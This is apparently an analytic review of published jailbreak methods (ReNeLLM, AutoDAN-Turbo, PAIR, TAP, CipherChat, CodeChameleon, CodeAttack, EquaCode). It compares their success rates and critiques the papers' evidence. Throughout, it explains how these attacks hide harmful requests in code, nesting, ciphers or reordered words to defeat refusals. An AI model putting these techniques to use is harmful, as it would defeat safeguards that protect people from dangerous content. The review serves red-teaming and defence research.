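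Zhou and colleagues tested ReNeLLM independently, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They measured an attack success rate of 87% on GPT-3.5, the same as Ding and colleagues reported in the original paper. Their rates were about 20 points lower than the original ones on GPT-4 (38%) and Llama-2-7B (31%), but higher on Llama-2-13B (69%, compared with 50.1%).

### Rewriting and nesting separately

To see what each stage contributes, Ding and colleagues tested two of the rewriting functions and one scenario, separately and together:

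| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shortened | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Misspelt | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Code completion | 95.4 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Code completion, with shortening added | 92.7 | 32.9 | 14.2 | 2.3 | 10.4 |
| Code completion, with misspelling added | 90.2 | 37.5 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
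| Full ReNeLLM | 86.9 | 58.9 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

On Llama 2, each stage rarely worked alone, but together they worked on about a fifth of requests. On GPT-3.5, the code scenario was enough by itself, and each added rewriting slightly lowered the success rate. Garbling the request doesn't help the attack if the model will complete the document anyway. Ding and colleagues' conclusion that both stages are indispensable therefore holds for Llama 2 but not for GPT-3.5.

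The last row is hard to interpret because the full method uses more functions and scenarios than the rows above it and also had up to 20 tries on Claude 2, while the fixed combinations seem to have had one. Some of the rise from 26.9% to 69.6% on Claude 2 must come from the extra tries. The test also leaves out table filling and text continuation, so it doesn't show whether three scenarios are better than one.

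### The "execution priority" explanation

Ding and colleagues suggest that a nested prompt contains two instructions, an outer one to finish the document and a harmful inner one. They argue that the model normally takes account of both and prioritises safety, but that rewriting and nesting shift its priority towards the outer task, and so towards being useful.

The evidence is a set of coloured maps for three requests, showing the model's "attention" to each word. For a plain request, the command and the harmful verb scored highest. Rewriting the request spread the scores out, though the model still refused. After nesting, words in the outer task scored highest and the model complied.

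Despite their name, these scores measure the size of the gradient at each word rather than attention weights, and the two measures can disagree. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports mixed evidence. Serrano and Smith found that removing the highest attention weight often left a classifier's prediction unchanged. But Wiegreffe and Pinter improved a simpler network by giving it the attention weights that another network had learned, so the weights do capture something useful.

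Gradients avoid the objection to attention weights, but they describe only very small changes, a limitation that GCG's designers had to work around. A map of either kind can show which words the output is sensitive to, or where information might be coming from, but it can't show that a model has ranked usefulness above safety. The scores could also spread out simply because a nested prompt is much longer. A fair test would compare successful nested prompts with failed ones of the same length, which the paper doesn't do.

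Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, come closer to one, though they didn't test ReNeLLM. They measured real attention weights across all layers and heads of four open models during GCG attacks, with the suffix fixed at 60 tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the median attention to the harmful request was about 0.8 of its normal level at the start of the search and about 0.3 at the end. Suffix length can't explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3, because it was fixed. They then made the models' attention more concentrated, and attacks succeeded less often. They point out that this change could work either by restoring attention to the request or by making the model stop attending to it altogether, so the cause remains open. Cutting one route at a time, as in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, is a more direct test of what an attack depends on.

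Asking models to classify the prompts gives better evidence for the priority explanation. GPT-4 identified 89.4% of ReNeLLM's prompts as harmful, yet answered more than half of them when given them as requests. A follow-up paper, *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), found that Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 84% of 500 ReNeLLM prompts as harmful but resisted only 8%. These models could evidently detect the harm and didn't act on it, although being asked to look for harm may be what makes them notice it.

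GPT-3.5, by contrast, may fail to recognise the harmful intent rather than recognise it and give the task priority over safety. As a classifier, it identified only 17.7% of the finished prompts as harmful. It had already judged the rewritten requests harmful during the search, so the nesting probably hid the intent.

### Defences

Ding and colleagues tested their explanation by adding instructions to the prompt. If the trouble is one of priority, an instruction to put safety first should help more than a general reminder to be safe. The table gives the remaining ASR in per cent:

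| Added instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be useful | 95.9 | 74.7 | 50.3 | 77.4 |
| Be safe and useful | 94.8 | 48.4 | 15.8 | 54.9 |
| The same, and put safety first | 82.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| The same, and examine the request before answering | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The prediction held for every model except GPT-3.5, which improved greatly only when told to examine the request. This again suggests that GPT-3.5 hadn't detected the harm. But a model that refused everything would also score zero, and the paper doesn't report how the instructions affected harmless requests.

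The follow-up paper makes that measurement for a similar defence, goal prioritisation, which cut ReNeLLM's ASR on Qwen 2.5 7B from 100% to 8% under a keyword judge but also lowered the MMLU score from 72% to 61%. SAGE, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the model check both the content and the surrounding task before it replies. It reduced the ASR to 1% and left MMLU at 71%.

Fine-tuning generalised poorly. After the 2023 study trained Llama-2-13B to resist attacks in the code scenario, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to zero for table filling but was still 88.1% for text continuation. Table filling looks like the code scenario and text continuation doesn't, so the training seems to have taught the model to refuse a certain kind of document rather than the request inside it.

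Ding and colleagues also tried three existing safeguards on 368 prompts that had worked on every model. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the replies. A windowed perplexity filter stopped 4.1% of the prompts, because most of each prompt is ordinary text. RA-LLM did best, stopping 28% with Llama 2 and 24% with Claude 2. It makes several copies of a prompt, deletes random parts of each, and blocks the prompt if the model refuses too many of the copies.

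Later filters are much better at catching these prompts. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ReNeLLM on GPT-4o with 417 harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR) was 76% without a filter. Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying unsafe text, flagged 90% of the prompts, and 3% of cases got past its checks on both the prompt and the reply. Llama Guard also wrongly flagged 6% of harmless requests on similar subjects. OpenAI's moderation service still missed 39% of the cases at both stages.

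## How AutoDAN-Turbo accumulates attack strategies

AutoDAN-Turbo keeps short written descriptions of what seems to have made one prompt work better than another, and uses them on later requests. GPTFuzzer keeps whole templates instead, and ReNeLLM carries nothing over from one try to the next.

### Three methods called AutoDAN

The name comes from DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a role-play jailbreak that ChatGPT users wrote by hand in 2022. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, used a genetic algorithm to write such prompts automatically. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak and has a language model produce variants. A variant scores well if it makes the target likely to open its reply affirmatively, so the algorithm minimises the same loss as GCG. The best variants go into the next generation unchanged. To make the rest, the algorithm picks parents, favouring those with higher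 scores, swaps sentences between them and has the language model reword some of the results. It also scores each word by averaging the scores of the prompts that contain it, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with the highest-scoring words. The method needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients.

Also in October 2023, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released another paper called *AutoDAN*. Their method uses gradients to build readable suffixes without starting from a handwritten prompt. They report that these suffixes pass perplexity filters easily and transfer to closed models better than unreadable ones.

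AutoDAN-Turbo was published a year after the genetic algorithm and shares two authors with it, but uses few of its methods. It is a black-box attack, most similar to PAIR and TAP.

### PAIR and TAP

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge model grades the reply, and the attacker uses the reply and the grade to revise the prompt. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) ran PAIR in 30 parallel streams of up to three iterations each. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that PAIR's prompts often partially trigger a model's internal recognition of harm, but too weakly to produce a stable refusal.

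TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) explores several revisions at once. With the settings in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, it makes four revisions of each surviving prompt, discards those that are off-topic or score badly, and keeps at most 10 for the next level, down to a depth of 10. *DACE* (2026) treats the difference between TAP's and PAIR's success rates as a measure of what the branching adds, if both use the same attacker and judge. The branching may not add much, since in the tests in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, PAIR averaged 22.8% over eight models and TAP 26.0%.

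Neither method saves the approaches it finds. If PAIR needs 50 queries to find an approach that works on one request, it has to find that approach again for the next request.

### From a rise in score to a strategy

AutoDAN-Turbo gives language models four roles. The attacker writes prompts, the target replies, the scorer grades each reply out of 10, and the summariser describes what made one attempt better than another. One model can fill several roles. In the main experiments, Google's Gemma 7B was the scorer, and either Gemma 7B or Llama 3 70B served as both attacker and summariser.

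AutoDAN-Turbo defines a strategy as any information in the prompt text that raises the score when added. When one attempt at a request scores higher than another, the summariser compares both prompts and both replies and explains the difference. It also receives the names of the strategies already in the library and an instruction to avoid duplicates. The new entry contains a name, a one-sentence definition, the higher-scoring prompt as an example, and the increase in score.

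Each entry also has a key that the program uses to find it again. The key is an embedding of the lower-scoring reply, which is a list of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists. The reply is used because a strategy that overcame one refusal may also overcome a similar one.

Before each new attempt, the program embeds the target's latest reply and finds the 2k entries with the closest keys. From these it keeps the k entries with the largest rises. The attacker's next instruction depends on the largest rise among them:

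- Above 5, the attacker gets that one strategy and must use it.
- Between 2 and 5, it gets every strategy in that range and may combine them.
- Below 2, it gets the strategies as a list of things to avoid, and has to try something new.

The first attempt at a request uses no strategy, because there is no reply to look up.

Suppose that one attempt at request A scores 2 and a later one scores 6.5. The summariser calls the difference strategy S, and the program stores it with a rise of 4.5. Later, the first attempt at request B, on another subject, scores 1.5. The library by then has five entries, and k is 2:

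| Strategy | Similarity of its key to the new reply | Rise in score | Among the closest four | Given to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.91 | 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| T | 0.88 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| U | 0.86 | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| V | 0.80 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| W | 0.42 | 7.0 | No | No |

W has the largest score rise, but it overcame a different kind of reply, so the attacker gets S and U and combines them in a prompt that scores 8. The summariser names the combination X, which enters the library with a score rise of 6.5. Its key is the failed first reply to request B. When the target next refuses in that way, the attacker will probably get only X.

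The summariser's explanation of why the score rose is a guess, because the two prompts can differ in many ways and AutoDAN-Turbo doesn't test a strategy on its own before storing it. The recorded rise comes from a single comparison, and the published algorithms have no step that lowers it if the strategy later fails. GPTFuzzer, by contrast, updates a template's average reward every time it selects that template.

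Five evaluators from outside the research team checked Gemma's work as scorer and summariser. They chose the most suitable score for each of 42 replies and the best-fitting strategy description for each of 20 prompts. Their agreement with Gemma, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.85 for scores and 0.81 for descriptions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement with Llama-2-70B, a much larger model, was only 0.29 for scores and 0.63 for descriptions. Gemma's descriptions therefore usually fit the prompts, but this test can't show whether the feature described raised the score.

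AutoDAN-Turbo may not depend much on exact scores. In one variant, the scorer only classed each reply as better than the previous one, worse, or not significantly different. After 20 queries per request, this variant had an ASR of 34.4% on Llama 3 70B, compared with 38.8% for the standard version, and 33.9% on Gemma 7B, compared with 34.2%.

### Warm-up, lifelong learning and test

The library starts empty, so in the warm-up stage the attacker has no strategies to guide it. It makes up to 150 attempts at each of 50 requests. The program then draws random pairs of attempts at the same request and sends the summariser each pair in which one attempt scored higher than the other.

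In the lifelong-learning stage, the program goes through HarmBench's 400 requests five times. It now retrieves strategies and compares each attempt with the one before. It moves on when an attempt scores above 8.5, or after 150 attempts. In the test stage, it keeps the library fixed and goes through the same 400 requests once more, without the summariser.

The paper reports a temperature of zero throughout, which makes a model give the same output for the same input. This is hard to reconcile with the warm-up, in which the attacker has to produce many different prompts from one instruction. Perhaps the setting applied only to some of the models.

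*AutoDAN-Turbo* also describes the strategies as discovered from scratch, without human intervention. But the summariser's instructions include a list of 40 terms for kinds of persuasion that it may use to name strategies. The terms alone can't explain the results, since PAP, a baseline that uses 40 persuasion techniques catalogued by people, averaged only 11.1%.

### Results on HarmBench

The table gives the ASR in per cent according to HarmBench's classifier. This classifier was not used in the search, so the tests avoid a flaw in TurboFuzzLLM's tests, which used the same classifier for the search and for scoring the results. Rainbow Teaming, the strongest baseline, uses eight strategies chosen by people.

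| Target | PAIR | TAP | Rainbow Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo, Gemma 7B attacker | AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama 3 70B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.8 | 8.3 | 19.8 | 36.6 | 34.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 18.4 | 15.2 | 24.2 | 34.6 | 35.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 6.9 | 8.4 | 20.3 | 42.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.6 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 30.3 | 36.3 | 38.2 | 63.0 | 62.4 |
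| Gemini Pro | 43.0 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 66.3 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.6 | 35.8 | 51.7 | 83.8 | 88.5 |
| Average | 22.8 | 26.0 | 33.1 | 56.4 | 57.7 |

The 74.3% higher success rate claimed in the abstract is a relative increase over Rainbow Teaming, equal to 24.6 percentage points. An attacker model ten times the size hardly improved the average success rate.

The researchers also scored replies with StrongREJECT, which grades how useful a harmful reply is from 0 to 1. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25 with the larger attacker, and Rainbow Teaming averaged 0.13. If failed attempts scored zero, the successful ones averaged only about 0.43, so many of the replies counted as jailbreaks were probably vague or incomplete.

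In a wider comparison across 29 models, AutoDAN-Turbo with the Gemma attacker had an average success rate of 76.2%. Some of these models had little safety training; Zephyr, for example, answered 65.8% of the requests with no attack. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 3.0% of requests with Claude 2 and 1.6% with Claude 2.1, about the same as the 2.0% that each model answered without an attack. On Llama-2-7B, GCG reached 32.5% when it could use the model's gradients, about four points less than AutoDAN-Turbo.

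The library was built from the same requests used in the test, so an entry's example could be a prompt that had already worked on the request being tested. The researchers checked for this with requests from other datasets, and the ASR fell by less than 4%, so reusing old solutions explains little of the result.

### How many queries the library takes

AutoDAN-Turbo's successful attacks in the test stage took an average of 6.7 queries, compared with 52.6 for PAIR and 51.7 for TAP. These averages leave out failures. If every failed request used all 150 allowed queries, the averages over all requests would be about 69 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 126 for PAIR. AutoDAN-Turbo would then need 45% fewer queries than PAIR, rather than 87% fewer.

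They also leave out the queries that built the library. The paper reports how the ASR grew during lifelong learning, here for Llama 3 70B with the Gemma attacker:

| Queries per request | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| 15 | 16.5 | 14.7 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 21.5 | 22.2 | 38.8 |
| 25 | 21.5 | 24.4 | 46.0 |
| 75 | 21.5 | 24.4 | 52.7 |
| 125 | 21.5 | 24.4 | 63.8 |

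With few queries, AutoDAN-Turbo is hardly better than PAIR. On Gemma 7B, AutoDAN-Turbo led at 10 and 25 queries, and PAIR led at 15 and 20. AutoDAN-Turbo needed 125 queries per request, or 50,000 in all, to reach the result in the main table.

PAIR and TAP make no progress after 25 queries, which is suspicious. More random tries alone greatly raised ReNeLLM's success rate on Llama 3 8B, so 100 extra attempts should solve at least a few more requests. For Llama 2 and Gemini Pro, the plateaus also match the figures in the wider HarmBench comparison to the decimal. The baselines may have stopped at their standard settings, in which case the table exaggerates how much better AutoDAN-Turbo uses a large budget.

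### Moving the library and adding to it

To test whether strategies work on other models, the researchers built a library of 21 strategies with Llama-2-7B as the target and then kept it fixed. With Llama-2-7B also as the attacker, the ASR was 27.5% on the original target, 41.3% on Llama 3 70B and 48.0% on Gemini Pro. Other methods also found the latter two models easier to attack, so the higher figures don't mean that the strategies became more effective when transferred.

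The experiment doesn't include a run in which the same attacker has no library, which would show how much the strategies contributed. A rough substitute is to compare Gemma's results as attacker against Llama 3 70B with two different libraries. It succeeded on 56.8% of requests with the 21 borrowed strategies and on 63.8% in the main test with its own library, so most of the success seems to carry over with a borrowed library. Allowing the library to keep growing on the new target changed the ASR by between −0.3 and +4.9 points. The Llama-2-7B attacker found no new strategies.

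People can also write entries themselves. The researchers converted seven published attacks into the library's format, among them ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon. They added them either at the start, when the library was empty, or after 3,000 iterations without a new discovery:

| Target | Attacker | ASR, nothing added | Added at the start | Added late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Gemma 7B | 36.6 | 38.4 | 40.8 |
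| Llama-2-7B | Llama 3 70B | 34.3 | 36.3 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Gemma 7B | 73.8 | 74.4 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 90.2 | 93.4 |

Late additions helped more, and the library ended up with 12 to 14 extra strategies although people had supplied only seven. The researchers suggest that a full library offers more strategies to combine the new ones with. The results also show that the automatic search had missed useful ideas that people had found. The starting figure for GPT-4 Turbo with the Gemma attacker is uncertain, because the table for this experiment gives 73.8% and the main table gives 83.8%. If the higher figure is right, the additions didn't help in that case.

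### Later tests

A year later, two of the original researchers, Liu and Xiao (2025), used the published library in *AutoDAN-Reasoning* with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as attacker and scorer. The standard method succeeded on 67.8% of HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 68.9% against the 70B version, but on only 21.2% against OpenAI's o4-mini.

They then had the attacker write eight prompts at each turn and kept the best, which raised the rate on o4-mini to 26.1%. A beam search, which tries combinations of strategies and extends the eight best, reached 33.7%. Liu and Xiao attribute the improvement to the combinations. However, going from single strategies to pairs takes at least 64 extra prompts with these settings, so some of the advantage over the best of eight may come from making more attempts.

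Other groups have mostly used AutoDAN-Turbo to test their own attacks or defences. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) tested it on Vicuna 13B and a version of Llama 3 modified to suppress refusals, with Llama Guard blocking harmful replies. Of 50 AdvBench requests, AutoDAN-Turbo had three verified successes on Vicuna and eight on the modified Llama 3. PAIR succeeded on five with each model and GPTFuzzer on ten. The attacks can't be ranked from these results, because AutoDAN-Turbo had a maximum of 20 rounds per request while the others had 50, and the attacker models differed. The results do suggest that the filter greatly reduces AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate, since the original paper reports 97.6% on an unfiltered Vicuna 13B, though with other requests and a larger budget.

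Soosahabi and Namsani also tested a defence aimed at the scorer. When the filter detected a harmful reply, it sent back a harmless one designed to look like a successful attack. Against this defence, AutoDAN-Turbo had no verified successes on either model. On the modified Llama 3, 26 of the 50 runs stopped at a false success. On Vicuna, most runs used up their budget, perhaps because misleading scores had led AutoDAN-Turbo to choose worse strategies.

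*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that training a model to check its answer before giving it made the model substantially more robust to AutoDAN-Turbo. The attack used a fixed library built against a different model, so it could not learn strategies suited to the defence.

The size of a library seems to vary a lot between runs. *Diagnose Before You Refine* reports a library of 55 strategies, built with Llama-2-7B from 150 requests, while the original transfer experiment had 21. The summariser determines what counts as a new strategy, so the number of strategies is a poor measure of how many distinct weaknesses the search has found.

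### Whether this is mutation

PAIR and TAP fit the definition of mutation-based optimisation well, since a model rewrites a prompt and a judge decides which versions to build on. AutoDAN-Turbo also produces varied prompts and selects by score, but in its published algorithm the attacker writes a new prompt from the request and the retrieved strategies rather than revising the previous prompt. The previous reply only determines which strategies the attacker gets. Liu and Xiao later added the latest attempt and its result to the attacker's instructions, which brought the method closer to PAIR.

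AutoDAN-Turbo mainly carries abstract descriptions of strategies from one request to the next, whereas GPTFuzzer keeps a pool of texts that can go straight to the target. TurboFuzzLLM's transfer mutation falls between the two, because it applies the change that improved one template to another without putting the change into words. *AutoDAN-Turbo* divides earlier attacks into optimisation-based and strategy-based ones, and presents its method as an answer to the limits of the second kind.

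AutoDAN-Turbo can be called a mutation method because of the examples in its strategy library. Every entry includes the prompt that scored higher, and the attacker model is instructed to imitate that prompt. A new prompt may therefore be derived from an old one almost as directly as a GPTFuzzer template is from its seed. Running the attack with only the strategies' names and definitions would show how much the abstract strategies contribute, but the paper reports no such test. AutoDAN-Turbo varies and selects prompts, but it carries forward strategies with sample prompts attached, so on the available evidence "mutation" describes it only loosely.

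## How CodeChameleon hides a request in a code task

CodeChameleon applies a fixed transformation to every request and places the result in a fixed programming task. It doesn't search for a prompt or use feedback from the target model. Lv and colleagues designed it to improve on attacks that wrote requests in cipher.

### Cipher attacks

In CipherChat, the attacker writes the request in a cipher such as Morse code or the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The prompt explains the cipher and includes examples of harmful exchanges written in it. The model replies in cipher, and a simple program decodes the reply.

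In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives their results for English questions about crime. Annotators checked 50 replies per cipher and called a reply valid if it was natural and relevant. The unsafe share is the percentage of all 199 replies that GPT-4 judged unsafe.

| Cipher | Valid, GPT-3.5 | Valid, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe, GPT-4 |
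|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 0 | 94 | – | 73.4 |
| Morse | 0 | 86 | – | 55.3 |
| ASCII codes | 48 | 100 | 37.2 | 68.3 |
| SelfCipher | 100 | 96 | 38.2 | 70.9 |

A cipher attack can't work on a model that can't read the cipher, and GPT-3.5 could read neither Caesar nor Morse. Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models are less safe when prompted in cipher. With ASCII codes, much of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from how well they understand the code. Dividing the share of replies that were unsafe by the share that were valid suggests that about 78% of GPT-3.5's valid replies were unsafe, compared with 68% of GPT-4's.

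The SelfCipher prompt describes the conversation as being in cipher, but everything is in ordinary language. Both models understood it, yet GPT-4 was still much less safe. SelfCipher worked about as well on GPT-4 as the real ciphers did, while the same harmful examples without the pretence produced unsafe replies only 1% of the time. Some of CipherChat's success may therefore come from how the prompt frames the conversation rather than from the unfamiliar text.

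Yuan and colleagues also found that ciphers absent from the pretraining data didn't work. CodeChameleon avoids this limit by giving the model the decoding rule.

### Rearranging the request

Lv and colleagues hypothesise that a safety-trained model first detects whether a request has malicious intent, then generates a response that depends on the intent it detected. If so, an attack must get past the first stage but leave the request clear enough for the second.

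CodeChameleon does this by changing the order of the words. One of its rules takes the words in odd positions first, then those in even positions. The sentence "Write a short poem about spring rain" becomes:

Write short about rain a poem spring

The original order can be recovered by counting the words, putting the first four back in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, and putting the other three in positions 2, 4 and 6. Another rule reverses the word order. A third sorts the words by length and records each one's original position. A fourth arranges them in a binary tree, a branching structure in which each word leads to at most two others.

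Lv and colleagues call this encryption, but it uses no secret key and leaves every word readable. The prompt includes a short piece of code that describes how to restore the original order. The model reads this code as text and, without anyone running it, predicts the result in the same way that it predicts any other text.

The rest of the prompt presents the scrambled sentence as a problem for an unfinished program to solve. The model has to complete the program by writing its answer to the request in the missing parts. ReNeLLM's code scenario also asks for a completed program, but leaves the request as a readable sentence. CodeChameleon adds instructions against refusing, similar to those that Wei and colleagues tested, so it exploits competing objectives as well as mismatched generalisation.

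### Results on seven models

Lv and colleagues used 820 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the ASR in per cent for CodeChameleon and four of the six other attacks they tested:

| Target | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | CipherChat | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.3 | 65.6 | 3.0 | 16.2 | 86.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 38.0 | 37.6 | 7.8 | 23.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | – | – | 4.6 | 8.6 | 74.5 |
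| Vicuna-7B | 98.4 | 91.7 | 97.2 | 41.1 | 68.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 93.9 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 83.3 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 13.7 | 37.2 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 26.3 | 57.6 | 86.6 |
| Average | 46.2 | 48.6 | 34.7 | 38.3 | 77.5 |

CodeChameleon did best on all the Llama 2 and GPT models but worse than GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on both Vicuna models. Its average is 28.9 points above AutoDAN's, though the paper's conclusion gives the lead as 29.8. AutoDAN's average leaves out Llama-2-70B, and on the six models with results for both attacks, the lead is 29.4 points.

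GPT-4-1106 is a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. Some later papers attribute the 86.6% to GPT-4o, which OpenAI didn't release until three months after the CodeChameleon paper.

To check the judge, three of the researchers labelled 100 of GPT-4-1106's replies by hand, and their majority verdict agreed with GPT-4's 93% of the time. This is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it seems, because if about 87% of the replies were jailbreaks, a judge that called every reply a jailbreak would have agreed about 87% of the time.

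### What each part contributes

The choice of rearrangement made a considerable difference on Llama 2:

| Target | Reversed | Sorted by length | Odd then even | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 70.7 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 86.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.5 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 46.2 | 61.0 | 71.0 | 74.5 |

The odd-even rule beat the length rule on the two larger models, although Lv and colleagues name the length and tree rules as the most effective. Their conclusion that larger models are no safer roughly holds for the odd-even rule, but with reversed word order the ASR was about 24 points lower on the largest model than on the smallest.

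CodeChameleon also compares the code task with a prose version. Each was tested with the request unchanged, with its words rearranged, and with its words rearranged and the decoding rule included. Unchanged requests rarely succeeded. Rearranging the words raised the attack success rate by 24% in prose and 63% in code, and leaving out the decoding rule lowered it by 39%, 47% and 30.5% on the three Llama 2 models. These figures are presumably percentage points. The code version did better than prose in every setting, most clearly on the two smaller models.

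Both versions contained the instructions against refusing, so the test doesn't measure how much the instructions contributed. They weren't enough by themselves, since unchanged requests rarely worked, but they may be necessary. When Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) removed similar wording from their own code-based attack in *CodeMimicry*, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 90% to 32%.

### CodeAttack and EquaCode

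Other code attacks give some idea of whether the request has to be hidden. *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024), published a month after CodeChameleon, also turns a request into a code-completion task. It stores the request in a common data structure and leaves the model to write the decoding step, which CodeChameleon supplies in full. The string version keeps the request in one readable piece, the queue version splits it into words, and the stack version also reverses their order.

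Ren and colleagues tested eight models on AdvBench with one attempt per request. The ASR in per cent was:

| Target | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94 | 92 | 84 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 22 | 28 | 80 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 12 | 32 | 81 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 89 | 87 | 84 |
| Claude 2 | 24 | 36 | 84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33 | 88 | 54 |
| Llama-2-70B | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 93 | 93 | 82 |
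| Average | 51 | 68 | 78 |

Ren and colleagues take the rising average as evidence that safety training generalises less well the further an input is from natural language. But the rise from queue to stack comes entirely from Claude 2 and the two GPT-4 models. The attack succeeded less often on the other five models with the stack than with the queue, and they found that smaller models often misread the stack and took the first word as the whole task. Their claim that CodeAttack works more than 80% of the time on every model also depends on choosing the best data structure for each one.

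CodeChameleon also suggests that the attack works because training on code gives a model a bias towards finishing code, which outweighs safety. The paper tests this second explanation by putting an ordinary sorting algorithm in front of the attack. The attack success rate on 50 requests rose from 36% to 54% on Claude 2 and from 32% to 42% on GPT-4-1106, although the algorithm did nothing to disguise the request. The rise fits a completion bias, but longer code is also further from the examples used in safety training, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

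Changing the programming language also had a large effect. On Claude 2, the string version succeeded 24% of the time in Python and 74% in Go. Ren and colleagues attribute this to Go being rarer in training data. But C++, which they count among the popular languages, reached 72%.

*EquaCode* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) keeps the request readable and wraps it in two tasks. It rewrites the request as an equation made of words, whose unknown is the steps of the answer, then has the model solve the equation by completing a program. In the paper's tests on six models with 50 requests, the average attack success rate was 17.3% for a plain-language version, 44.7% for the equation alone, 65.7% for the code alone and 87.3% for the two together.

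The code part of EquaCode and the string version of CodeAttack both leave the request readable, yet they worked on more than half of requests on average. A code task can therefore prevent a refusal without hiding the request. Rearranging the request seems to matter more on models that resist the code format itself, such as the Llama 2 models in CodeChameleon's tests.

### Whether better coders are more exposed

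Lv and colleagues attribute CodeChameleon's weaker results on Vicuna to the model's weaker coding ability. This is plausible because other methods jailbroke Vicuna easily, which suggests that many of CodeChameleon's failures probably occurred when Vicuna could not decode the request or complete the task.

This suggests that the attack needs a minimum level of coding ability, but more ability beyond that level doesn't necessarily make a model more vulnerable. In the main results, the attack succeeded less often on larger Llama 2 models, though Lv and colleagues expect larger models to be better coders. Success didn't consistently rise with coding ability among the GPT models either. *EquaCode*, by Liang and colleagues, reports figures from earlier work in which CodeChameleon succeeded 84.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo (the weakest coder of the four), 22.3% on GPT-4, 51.5% on GPT-4o mini and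 92.7% on GPT-4o.

CodeLlama-70B allows a closer comparison because Meta made it by training Llama-2-70B further on code. In the CodeAttack results, the string version succeeded against CodeLlama-70B 93% of the time, compared with 40% for Llama-2-70B. The queue version's success rates were much closer, at 93% and 90%. The extra training might also have weakened CodeLlama-70B's refusals, regardless of its effect on coding ability.

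*Smoke and Mirrors* (2025) reports the opposite result for requests to write malicious software. Two code models, CodeLlama-13B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, resisted these attacks better than general models did, possibly because their developers had trained them to refuse such requests. A model's resistance may depend more on the content of its safety training than on how well it codes.

### Whether the model works in two stages

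Lv and colleagues ran two experiments on Llama 2 to support their hypothesis. First, they compared the models' decoded requests with the originals. Depending on the model and the rule, the wording was identical in 0% to 14% of cases, but GPT-4 judged the meaning to be the same in 86% to 97%.

The models evidently didn't follow the decoding rule exactly. Every word of the request was in the prompt, so they may have pieced together a likely sentence using the code as a guide. This is good enough for an attacker, and it confirms that the second stage of the hypothesis, understanding the request, usually succeeds.

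In the other experiment, Lv and colleagues left the request in plain words and started the model's reply with an agreeable opening. The models then complied in 88% to 99% of cases. The researchers see this as a strong sign that a model concentrates on answering once a request has got past the recognition stage.

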